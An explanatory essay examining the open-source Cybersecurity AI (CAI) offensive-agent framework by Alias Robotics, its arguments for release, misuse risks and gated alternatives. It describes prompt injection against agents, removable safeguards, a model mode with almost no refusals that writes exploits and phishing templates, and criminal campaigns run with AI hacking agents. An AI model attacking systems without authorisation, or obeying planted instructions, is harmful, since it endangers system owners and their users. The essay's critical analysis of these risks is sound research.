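# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on open-source offensive AI and the risk of misuse

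## Who is Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, and why release an AI hacking tool to everyone?

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches is a roboticist and security researcher, and the founder and chief scientist of Alias Robotics, a company in the Basque Country that protects robots against cyberattack. In April 2025 he and twelve co-authors published Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a framework for building AI agents that find security flaws in computer systems, exploit them and help to fix them. Each agent is a language model that plans, runs software tools, reads the results and continues over many steps. Anyone can download CAI, and it is dual-use, because an agent that can show a hospital the weak points in its network can also show them to an extortionist.

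The work belongs to offensive security, the practice of attacking systems, with or without permission, to find and exploit their weaknesses. Much of it is lawful and routine. In a penetration test, a company authorises a specialist, called a pentester, to break into its systems before a criminal does. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. People in the trade practise in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, where solving a challenge reveals a hidden string called the flag. Researchers now use the same challenges to test AI models.

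### From building robots to attacking them

Mayoral-Vilches writes in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), his doctoral thesis at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, that he began working on robot software in 2013. A year later he joined the group that started the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a set of free software libraries through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. In 2018, after five years of building robots, he turned to their security. According to CompassList's company profile *Alias Robotics*, he and his brother David founded the company in 2017.

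The thesis contains the reasoning that later led to CAI. Mayoral-Vilches argues that robot makers neglect security and leave the problem to the factories that buy the machines. Because a robot is a network of networks, it has too many possible ways in for anyone to guard them all. He therefore proposes attacking robots first, as an intruder would, to find the holes and close them. Doing this by hand takes time and scarce skill, so the attacks have to be automated. He started the doctorate in 2020 to lay the groundwork for an artificial intelligence that hacks robots better than any human. The Spanish version of the preface, unlike the English one, adds that the purpose is to fix the flaws before the first attacks come. During the doctorate, he and his colleagues built security tools for ROS 2, surveyed robot engineers about their attitudes to security, and wrote Akerbeltz, a demonstration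 of ransomware for industrial robots.

PentestGPT, a product of those years, appeared in 2023 with Mayoral-Vilches as third author. Its language model planned the test, and the pentester carried out the steps. The work won a Distinguished Artifact Award at the USENIX security conference in 2024, according to Sessionize's *Víctor Mayoral Vilches*, a speaker biography. It also "sparked widespread controversy", in the words of Swiss Cyber Storm's *Cybersecurity AIs*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2024. CAI goes further than PentestGPT because its agent runs the tools itself.

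### How CAI works

The free version of CAI does not include a language model. The user connects one of more than 300 available models, and CAI supplies everything else, as Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, a condensed account for a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The model reasons about its goal, picks a tool (a command line, a web search, a short program or a connection to another machine), reads the output and reasons again. Different instructions turn the same model into agents that attack, defend or hunt for bug bounties. Agents can hand tasks to each other, so that one exploits a flaw and another verifies the result. CAI logs every step, and a person can interrupt at any time to correct the agent. Human oversight is central to the design because the team considers fully autonomous security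 systems premature. In one demonstration, an agent found an industrial mobile robot on a network, discovered that it still used its factory password, and found evidence in its logs that someone had switched off its protective stop zones.

### The access argument

In the framework's documentation, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, Alias Robotics asks whether it is ethical to give such a tool away. It answers with two principles, one about access and the other about honesty.

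The first principle is that advanced security tools should be available to the whole security community, "not just well-funded private companies or state actors". Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for it in *CAI*, the original April paper. States are already developing AI for hacking, and North Korea has reportedly set up a centre with about 90 experts to work on it. Bug bounties are a good way to find flaws, but only a small fraction of organisations run them successfully. Most of these are large, so small and medium-sized firms are mostly left out. A few platforms, chiefly HackerOne and Bugcrowd, handle most programmes. They bind customers with exclusive contracts and train their own AI on the reports researchers submit, and the median report waits about 9.7 days for assessment. A cheap agent that a non-specialist can operate would let smaller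 firms look for flaws in their own systems.

As evidence for that last step, the team offers a trial in which two groups used CAI for one week each to find flaws in public bug bounty programmes. The first group were non-professionals, a label that covered people with no security background, amateur testers and "researchers with varying levels of experience". The second group were three leading Spanish bounty hunters, whom the team paid. The non-professionals reported six findings and the professionals four. The severity scores below run from 0 to 10.

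| Group | Finding | Severity | Response, April 2025 | Response, condensed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Map-service key exposed in a web page | 6.5 | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Non-professionals | User accounts listable without login | 5.3 | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Non-professionals | No limit on number of requests | 6.5 | Informative | Informative |
| Non-professionals | Details of request limits disclosed | 6.1 | Rejected | Rejected |
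| Non-professionals | Mismatched encryption certificate | 5.4 | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| Non-professionals | Publicly known flaw from 2021 | 7.4 | None listed | Confirmed |
| Professionals | Bypass of a link protection | 4.3 | Awaiting triage | Triaged |
| Professionals | Unsafe redirect in a profile field | 4.3 | Awaiting triage | Triaged |
| Professionals | Interceptable traffic in a phone app | 7.4 | Out of scope | Out of scope |
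| Professionals | Database injection flaw | 7.5 | Awaiting triage | Triaged |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the platforms' responses "confirmed that the bugs identified were valid", and later refer to six valid vulnerabilities. Their own table does not support this. One of the six reports was rejected, and another was marked "informative", which means it may be accurate but calls for no fix. Two were duplicates, probably of real flaws that somebody else had reported first. One was acknowledged, and one received no response, though the condensed version lists it as confirmed. So perhaps four of the six were real, and the table shows no reward for any of them.

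The other claim, that non-professionals found flaws at a rate comparable to experts, is weaker still. The paper doesn't give the number of non-professionals, so their rate can't be calculated. In April 2025 nobody had yet assessed three of the professionals' four findings. By the condensed version the platforms had triaged all three (checked the reports and taken them up), which puts the professionals ahead, but with ten findings in total I would not read much into the difference either way. No group worked without CAI, so the trial cannot show how much the tool contributed. The lack of such a group also undermines the team's statement that professionals with CAI can be faster than human-only teams at bounty hunting.

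The trial also doesn't match the argument, in which a small firm tests its own neglected systems. The participants instead tested companies that already ran bounty programmes and had other hunters looking at them, as the duplicates show. A firm that has never had a test is probably an easier target, so a novice might do better testing their own firm than in this trial. The trial's modest but relevant finding is that a group made up partly of beginners, with an agent and a week, produced some reports that a company's security staff accepted.

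### The transparency argument

Mayoral-Vilches had the second reason before CAI existed. According to the Swiss Cyber Storm abstract, AI companies are "undermining the security capabilities in their models" to avoid a public backlash. "Undermining" also appears in the Alias Robotics documentation, but the word in the April paper is "downplaying." Weakening a model's hacking skill arguably makes the model safer, whereas concealing the skill, which is the charge the April paper is meant to prove, misleads everyone who has to defend against it.

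The argument for release is that defenders prepare for the attackers they expect. If an AI company tests its model with single questions and no tools, the model will score low, and defenders who trust the score will prepare for weaker attackers than they will face. An open framework lets anyone connect the same model to real tools and see what it can do. In the introduction, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that some companies "might be downplaying" their systems' abilities, but in the conclusion they write that companies "knowingly underreport" them. In the trade press, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* (2025) gave underreporting as the reason for the release, without the "might".

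As evidence, the team tested seven language models on 23 CTF challenges. Each model ran in the simplest possible agent, with one set of instructions and one tool, a Linux command line. It had one attempt per challenge, with at most 100 exchanges. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 challenges and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 14. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 solved 13 each, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 11, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 solved 10 and 8. Only Claude solved a challenge rated hard. Running all the challenges cost $4.96 with Claude and $0.43 with o3-mini.

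These scores also matter for the access argument, because a free framework's usefulness depends on the model a user can get. The team reports a clear advantage for closed models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. But it counts DeepSeek V3 as closed, although DeepSeek had published the model's weights in December 2024. With that corrected, the best open-weight model solved 13 challenges (one of them with human help), as many as Gemini and more than GPT-4o. The gap was smaller than the team reported, which helps Mayoral-Vilches's case.

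The team says the 14 solved challenges directly contradict OpenAI's statement, in its published safety report on o3-mini, that the model "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities to indicate medium risk". But that statement is about a risk threshold and real systems, whereas a CTF challenge is a puzzle designed to have a solution. A model can be good at such puzzles and still fail against software in actual use, and o3-mini solved none of the hard ones. The team considers multi-stage practice machines, where an agent must take over a whole computer, a more realistic test than single puzzles. It ran only Claude on those, not o3-mini.

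The team did not run a better agent on the tasks behind OpenAI's assessment and compare the results, so it did not show that OpenAI understated o3-mini's ability. Its result is compatible with OpenAI's statement. But the result does show that a cheap model with one tool had real hacking skill in early 2025, so a reader who took "not medium risk" to mean "cannot hack" would have been wrong.

The evidence for intent is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point to a caveat in which OpenAI says its results are probably "lower bounds on model capability", because better tooling could raise them, and they read this as a hint of deliberate underreporting. It seems to me closer to the opposite, since a company that wanted to hide the gap would hardly print a warning about it. One can still complain that OpenAI should have closed the gap before publishing. They also fault Anthropic for reassuring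 the public that its models did not yet match expert human hackers. On the practice machines, CAI with Anthropic's Claude was slower than the fastest human in ten cases out of eleven, so the reassurance was fair at the time. The team's better objection is that Anthropic didn't say how soon its models would catch up.

The seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them with far stronger ones. In the condensed version, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeat the accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic with the same o3-mini example and no newer model. Whether or not the accusation was fair in 2025, extending it to what the companies say today would require a new comparison using current models and safety reports.

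The team's proposal for better testing has held up better. They proposed that before releasing a model, a company should test it as an agent with unrestricted tools, use real-world problems instead of simplified ones, let outsiders verify the results, and publish them in full. The 23-challenge comparison does not fully meet the second requirement. None of the four strictly requires giving everyone the attack tool, since a company could admit a few independent testers. The case for general release also depends on the idea that outsiders should be able to rerun a test without permission.

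### How open is CAI?

The free edition of CAI is less open than the word "open-source" suggests. The April paper describes the code as available "under an MIT license for research purposes". The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the software, so limiting it to research removes much of that permission. On *CAI PRO*, a page that compares the free and paid editions, Alias Robotics states that the free one is for research and education and that commercial work requires a paid licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude a field of use, such as business. By that definition the free edition is "source-available" software, which means people can read and change the code, but only some of them may use it for their work.

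The paid edition costs €350 a month or €3,990 a year before tax. On its product page, *CAI*, Alias Robotics promises subscribers features "6+ months ahead of open source". They also get unlimited use, within fair limits, of the alias models, language models that Alias Robotics trains for security work and does not include in the free edition. According to the detailed table in Alias Robotics' *CAI Pricing & Plans*, only paying customers get security consulting, deployment in a company, and paid bug bounties.

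This list fits poorly with the access argument, because the independent bounty hunters and small firms cited in that argument are largely the ones who have to pay. A beginner who repeated the one-week trial with the free edition and collected a reward would need a licence. Still, €350 is less than the price of eight hours of a specialist's time at €45 an hour, the rate the team uses in its own cost comparisons. The prices are fairly consistent with the claim that CAI makes security testing affordable, but not with the claim that it makes the best tools open.

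In its developer documentation, Alias Robotics asks researchers who use CAI for free to let it collect usage data "instead of payment", including usernames, internet addresses and patterns of tool use. The company says it collects the data to improve CAI and publish open research. The April paper faults the bounty platforms for building proprietary AI on what researchers submit to them, so users might reasonably ask how Alias Robotics's own data collection differs.

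Alias Robotics says it charges because training its alias1 model was expensive, as is running a 500-billion-parameter model in European data centres. It says subscriptions also pay for research and keep the basic edition free. These are ordinary reasons, and there is no cause to doubt them. But they fit poorly with the documentation's complaint that rivals pursue closed-source security AI "for pure economic return", since the company's own best model is closed.

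Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in both arguments for release. A free edition attracts users who may later subscribe, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put CAI's adoption at over 50,000 security professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies accused of understatement, make models that compete with alias1, which Alias Robotics advertises as better than OpenAI's GPT-5 at hacking contests and as having "zero refusals" for authorised testing. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but the company designed and ran both the trial and the model comparison and sells the products that the results support, so an independent replication would be much stronger evidence than another study by the same team.

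The European Union is also contributing €2,499,875 to the company's robot-protection project, according to the European Innovation Council's *Alias Robotics* page, and the same project co-funded CAI. The company's customers include states, which are among those who, under the first principle, should not have such tools to themselves. It offers governments private installations of its models on their own premises. In September 2026 it was one of 15 firms to reach the second phase of DIANA, NATO's technology programme, with €300,000 in funding, El Español reported in *Las españolas Vig-Sec Drones y Alias Robotics pasan a la segunda fase* (2026). On 1 December the Basque outlet Alea reported in *Alias Roboticsen AA erabili dute NATOren azken ziberdefentsa ariketetan* that NATO had tried out a platform from the company in Crossed Swords 2026, a cyber exercise in Estonia.

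## Does open release help criminals as well as defenders?

The access argument depends on CAI letting novices find security flaws. If it does, novice criminals can use it to find them too. Mayoral-Vilches cannot dismiss this risk by saying that the bug bounty trial had modest results, because a tool that does little for beginners also does little for the small firms he wants to help.

Mayoral-Vilches also cannot take CAI back, because deleting the original would not delete the copies that strangers have made. An attacker needs only one weak target and can pick it from the whole internet, while each defender has to find and repair their own flaws. The firms that neglect security most are probably the least likely to download CAI, so they would bear the risk of its release and get none of the benefit.

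In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes the skill of breaking into a system from the ability to do it with somebody else's tool. People who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb their profession's ethics along the way, which in his view is why murderous doctors are so rare. New attackers who simply download a tool would not have had that training.

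In the CAI documentation, Alias Robotics gives two reasons for release, access and transparency, and both concern what defenders gain. The company does not estimate there how much crime the release would add, so it never weighs the benefit against the harm. Its closest response to this concern is that states and rich companies should not be the only ones with such tools. If they already have them, withholding CAI deprives only people without their money. This argument holds well enough for an attacker like North Korea, which can build its own tools. It is weaker for petty criminals, who are as short of money and skill as small firms and benefit from the release in the same way.

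### What can the safeguards stop?

The documentation asks users not to commit cybercrime ("Pentest for good instead") and prohibits any use that breaks the law. This may warn off a student who doesn't know that testing a stranger's website can be illegal, but it won't deter someone who has already decided on extortion. The free edition's non-commercial licence mainly restrains honest businesses with a reputation to lose. Alias Robotics could presumably use the licence to demand the removal of an unlawful copy, but the company would have to find each copy first.

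CAI also has filters against dangerous commands and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to obey. These filters mainly protect the person running CAI. An agent probing a hostile machine may read planted text meant to turn it against its owner, and a filter can block the resulting command. The documentation describes no filter that checks whether the user has permission to attack the target. Because the code is public, a user with some programming knowledge could remove the filters and also turn off the usage tracking that might reveal misuse.

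Human supervision prevents accidents because a pentester can stop an agent that is drifting towards the wrong machine or about to crash a factory robot. When the user is a criminal, though, the criminal supervises the agent, and being able to correct it makes the attack more effective.

The strongest check on misuse of the free version of CAI comes from the company that provides the language model. If a user connects a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, that company can refuse requests, monitor use and close the account. But users choose the model, and CAI also works with models they run on their own computers, which no company monitors.

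### alias1 without refusals

Alias Robotics has gone in the opposite direction with its own model. In *alias1 Major Update*, a post of 30 March 2026, it announced Unrestricted Mode, a setting in which alias1 refuses almost nothing across all security work. That includes writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and doing what an intruder does after getting in. The company argues that makers of consumer chatbots designed their restrictions for other people, and that professionals need a model that won't refuse in the middle of a job.

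OpenAI's own *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) supports the complaint. In one of its examples, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw to confirm that a repair has succeeded. The standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. A pentester who has to prove that a customer's system is still vulnerable would find that a poor substitute.

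Alias Robotics acknowledges that the model reasons less well in Unrestricted Mode and may do worse at long operations that need planning. It therefore recommends the normal mode for reconnaissance and analysis, and the unrestricted one for producing attack code. The weaker reasoning makes Unrestricted Mode only slightly less useful to novices, who need the most help with planning, because they can follow the same advice and switch modes. The announcement also seems inconsistent with the product page, Alias Robotics' *alias1*, which advertises "Zero Refusals", since customers would have little need for an unrestricted mode if the normal one never refused.

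Alias Robotics lists authorised penetration tests, research and training as the intended uses, but the announcement mentions no vetting. According to the company's instructions for new customers, a user chooses a subscription at €350 a month, pays, and receives an access key. The instructions list no proof of identity beyond the payment and no evidence of permission to test anything. According to the product page, alias1 performs tasks that other models refuse, including writing templates for phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Penetration testers send such messages with the customer's consent to see whether staff fall for them, but sending the same text without consent is fraud.

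Alias Robotics has more control over its alias1 model than over the free code. It hosts the model itself, so it could cut off a customer it caught misusing it. It also offers a version that customers can run on their own premises, including on machines with no outside connection, and it would have much less control over that version.

### What would a criminal gain from CAI?

Criminals would still have plenty of tools without CAI, so the release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the additional harm it enables.

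*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon Web Services' security researchers, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control access to an organisation's network. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker got in by trying common passwords on a large scale. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

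The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the scripts, and relied on free hacking tools for much of the remaining work. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. When a target had installed its updates or closed the usual openings, the attacker mostly failed and moved on to an easier one. This supports the worry about uneven work, because one attacker of limited skill could search dozens of countries for poorly secured targets. It also shows that such an attacker could do this with ordinary AI services. The attack plans cited academic research on offensive AI agents, though AWS does not name it, so published work like Mayoral-Vilches's can reach criminals who never run the software.

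The attacker also had a tool much like CAI. The security company Team Cymru searched its own scans for an internet address that Amazon had shared. Its report *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* says the server at that address was running CyberStrikeAI, a free AI platform that coordinates more than 100 security tools. Traffic records also showed the server communicating with FortiGate devices. The platform's developer, who Team Cymru believes has some ties to the Chinese government, had published the code only in November 2025. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru counted 21 addresses running the platform.

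Team Cymru treats that count as a sharp rise in operational use, but it ties only one of the 21 to this campaign, and a pentester's server would look the same in a scan. It is also unclear how much CyberStrikeAI contributed, since AWS explains the break-ins without mentioning it. So the case shows that a criminal picked up an open AI hacking tool within about three months of its release, but not that the criminal needed it.

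The evidence on ARTEX, another free AI framework for penetration testing, is much stronger. It appeared in the summer of 2026 and works with any language model. In November the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. It added that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining privileged access (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026). The FBI also blamed ARTEX users for stealing about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions (warning reprinted in Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026).

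The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the code down in October, but it had already spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. The FBI cites another count of just over 1,600 in early November, so the total is uncertain, and some of the panels belong to researchers. Still, ARTEX is a clear example of a release that its author could not recall. The FBI also says that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so ARTEX's criminal users already practise the human oversight that CAI's designers recommend.

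In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reports numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA finds that the tools add speed and scale to attacks but leave the techniques unchanged. This is a reason to doubt that an open framework creates new kinds of attack, but more attacks of the existing kinds still mean more victims.

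CISA names five frameworks, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI but not CAI. The FBI, Team Cymru and AWS do not report any criminal use of CAI either. This counts somewhat in CAI's favour, but CISA offers its list only as examples, and investigators would find CAI harder to spot. They counted ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI by scanning the internet for the control panels and service labels that those tools expose, whereas CAI normally runs in a text window on the user's own machine.

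CAI's advantage over a general coding agent is convenience, since its attack instructions, tools and teams of agents come ready-made. Other people offer much the same. AppSec Santa (2026), a site that reviews security tools, counted at least 39 open-source AI projects for penetration testing by April 2026. *Let It Hack* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that freely available Qwen models, running locally, carried out several real exploits against a test system with no human help after the start. Alias Robotics announced in March 2026 that its alias models work inside general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so even its customers can do without the CAI framework.

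If CAI vanished today, criminals would probably lose little. They may have lost more in April 2025, when it came out seven months before CyberStrikeAI and more than a year before ARTEX. The defence that other tools exist is also somewhat circular, because every developer who relies on it adds another tool for the next developer to point to. An experiment could measure CAI's contribution by giving one group of novices CAI and another a coding agent with the usual free tools, then comparing how far each group gets on a test network. The bug bounty trial did not include such a comparison, so it cannot measure that contribution.

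### Open release or gated access?

OpenAI has chosen gated access, offering its most capable or permissive security models only to users it has vetted. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from an attacker. OpenAI admits that restrictions based on the request alone therefore obstruct honest work. Vetting users allows it to relax the restrictions for some people and keep them for everyone else.

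By May 2026 the scheme had three levels. The standard GPT-5.5 declines the published-flaw demonstration described above. At the second level, vetted users get the demonstration, but OpenAI says its safeguards still block attempts to steal login details, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, is for authorised penetration tests and similar work. In OpenAI's example, it builds an attack for a live target and tries it on a local test copy, while the middle level offers only to check systems the user owns.

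| Product | Who can get it | Help with attack work | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free CAI | Anyone | Depends on the connected model | No |
| alias1 in Unrestricted Mode | Paying subscribers | Almost unlimited | Yes, while the company hosts it |
| GPT-5.5, standard | General users | Restricted | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Demonstrations in authorised test settings | Yes |
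| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller vetted group, with stronger checks | Authorised attacks on real systems | Yes |

The last column shows the main argument for gating. If OpenAI misjudges a customer, it can close the account, but the developer of ARTEX could not stop copies from spreading. Gating can also give defenders a head start. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and similar in skill, but OpenAI released a stronger version in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the June version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The lead is small, but only the vetted group gets it.

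Vetted access has weak points too. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access to AI models on a large scale and using the stolen keys to fund further theft. A vetted customer's account would be worth stealing, and OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. Vetting also takes effort and lets somebody else decide who counts as a defender, which the access principle opposes. A bounty hunter with no employer may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

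However, OpenAI's vetted users also get fewer refusals, so the complaint about refusals is not an argument against vetting. Alias Robotics could ask alias1 customers to prove their identity and their permission to test, and still give those who pass everything Unrestricted Mode offers.

Schneier doubts that limits on hosted models will hold for long. He writes that small models anyone can run are just as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially in groups, and that people will share them without any restrictions. He is equally sceptical of having companies report malicious requests to the police, which he thinks might help for "a few months at best". He also argues that companies cannot remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, because repairing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. He hopes instead to use AI for defence.

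He gives no measurements for the claim that small models are equally good, but the behaviour of ARTEX's users supports his conclusion. The framework works with Claude and GPT, yet the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these had no noticeable restrictions when the user described the work as penetration testing. OpenAI also expected, in February 2026, that capable open-weight models would soon be widely available. The disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. A few months could matter a great deal to a software maker that uses them to fix its products, since the FortiGate attacker kept failing against updated systems. The delay would not have helped that attacker's victims, who had weak passwords, an old problem with a known remedy. Schneier's argument isn't a case for releasing attack tools, because he also holds that their spread increases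 the number of attackers.

Alias Robotics also objects that OpenAI's scheme makes Europe dependent. On 12 May 2026 OpenAI announced that dozens of European companies would get access, including the Spanish telecoms group Telefónica, as Sandle reported in *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*. When Telefónica's security business, Telefónica Tech, announced that it was joining, Alias Robotics published a post in Spanish about what the title describes as a strategic risk that Europe still refuses to face. The company called the alliance a symptom of a deeper contradiction in Europe. In *The rise of sovereign AI capabilities in cyber defense*, it argues that defence and critical infrastructure need "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that run on infrastructure the user fully controls.

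The risk is reasonable to raise, because a telecoms company that relies on a hosted American model for its defence can lose access through an outage, a change of terms or a US government decision. But Alias Robotics is not neutral, since it sells the alternative. Telefónica also invested in Alias Robotics in 2020. In *CAI at Telefónica Thinx*, Alias Robotics had described Telefónica as a strategic partner because it shared the vision of a technologically sovereign Europe.

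Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only European models on European machines, and those models need not be open to everyone. The company's own alias1 is closed. A European supplier could vet its customers as OpenAI does, which would give European companies a model under their own control without making it available to every criminal who can pay €350.

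## Must defenders adopt AI agents because attackers will?

Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors also defend CAI on grounds of urgency. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, conclude that defenders "must rapidly embrace Cybersecurity AI" and recommend CAI for the purpose. The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers are adopting AI agents.
2. Agents work faster than human defenders can respond.
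3. Defenders therefore need agents of their own.
4. Those agents should be open source.

### Are attackers using agents?

In April 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave North Korea's AI hacking centre, Research Center 227, as their main example. The centre is evidence of investment, but it does not show that agents have broken into systems. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most AI-driven attacks on software still existed only in research, although AI-assisted phishing and fraud were already widespread.

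By the end of 2026, the claim that attackers would use AI agents needed little defence. The evidence included the FortiGate and ARTEX attacks and, according to *Un agente de IA protagoniza un ciberataque en España* (Corpas, 2026), the first report to Spain's data protection agency of a personal data breach in which an AI agent had apparently looked for flaws and entered a system. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, which was still under investigation in September. In November, Amazon documented attackers who used AI to discover an unknown flaw and take full control of a server in 11 minutes (Huergo, 2026, *Hackers utilizan una inteligencia artificial para descubrir una vulnerabilidad desconocida*).

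Alias Robotics studied what attackers could do to consumer robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used CAI to test a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, giving it only the product names. They report 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The maker had put the same login details in every lawnmower, which exposed at least 267 of them. The window cleaner accepted commands from any device in Bluetooth range, so a stranger might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.

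The study doesn't show what the team concludes from it, that anyone with current AI tools can now do in hours what used to take specialists months. The operators who guided the agent included staff of a robot security company. The team estimates that experts working by hand would need about 33 hours for all three robots, or several person-weeks counting everyone involved, against roughly 7 hours with CAI, but it says these timings are approximate and not controlled measurements. An outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. So CAI perhaps made specialists three to five times faster, which would still be valuable to an attacker.

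### Are agents too fast for human defenders?

The April 2025 paper put CAI at 11 times human speed on average, and up to 3,600 times at particular tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the average, which comes from 54 CTF challenges, by difficulty. CAI was 799 times faster than people on the "very easy" challenges and 11 times faster on the medium ones. It was slightly slower than people on the easy and hard ones, and took 50% longer on the hardest. The "very easy" challenges account for two-thirds of all the human time, almost ten days. That is a strange amount for beginners' puzzles, and it suggests that the recorded time included time when people weren't working on them.

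Those runs used early models and measured puzzle-solving speed, which matters less than whether an intruder can finish before anyone reacts. Amazon's 11 minutes and the FBI's figure of under three hours are much better support, since a firm that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late in both cases.

However, speed matters less if the intruder finds no opening, as the FortiGate attacks showed. Guo and Potter's team points out that repairs are slow because organisations have to test them, resolve conflicts with other software and install them everywhere. An agent may write a repair in minutes, but those steps still take time.

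### The Attack/Defense experiment

Alias Robotics' main experiment on attack and defence used an Attack/Defense CTF, a contest in which each team protects its own machine while attacking the other team's identical one. Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, or 46 team deployments, on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both built with CAI and running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Teams earned points for capturing flags and keeping services running.

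Twelve matches were draws, usually because neither side captured anything, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

| Outcome | Deployments (of 46) | Rate | Compared with breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Defence ahead (p = 0.0193) |
| Patched, and services stayed fully up | 11 | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
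| Patched, services up, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Defence clearly wins if one patch is enough. But a patch that takes down a hospital's booking system is a poor defence, and the defenders' success rate fell by more than half when services had to stay up. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption.

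Balassone and colleagues interpret the last two comparisons as "near-parity", but a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. Attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, while defenders met the strictest standard 15.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 3.6 points in favour of defence to 29.7 points in favour of attack, so the data are consistent with equality but also with a large advantage for attackers.

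If 28.3% and 15.2% were the true rates, a standard approximation gives the number of deployments per side needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.283 × 0.717 + 0.152 × 0.848) ÷ (0.283 − 0.152)² ≈ 150

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 46 per side, the study would miss a real gap of this size about two times in three. To show parity, the team would have needed to decide beforehand how small a gap is negligible, then run enough matches to rule out anything larger.

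The strictest standard is also odd, because it counts a defender who patched nothing as a failure even if nobody got in. In the published match results, 18 of the 46 machines stayed fully available and free of intruders, but only 7 count as successes. Patched machines didn't fare better, as intruders entered 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones. Some patches may have come after the break-in, so these results don't mean patching is useless, but the 54.3% of machines patched is a poor measure of protection.

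The experiment also favoured the defending agents, which had full control of their machine, while attacking agents had only the target's address. This is realistic, since owners usually have that advantage, but it means the experiment cannot show whether AI is inherently better at attack or defence. The 15-minute limit cut short attacks that needed several stages, and people had to step in when agents got stuck.

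In the strictest comparison, the test that Balassone and colleagues used was less cautious than a paired test, although they call it conservative, meaning that it makes differences harder to find. Their test treats paired results as independent, which is conservative only if those results tend to rise and fall together. Here they tend to move in opposite directions, because a defender has failed by definition whenever an attacker gets into its machine. A paired test on the same machines gives p = 0.26 instead of 0.21.

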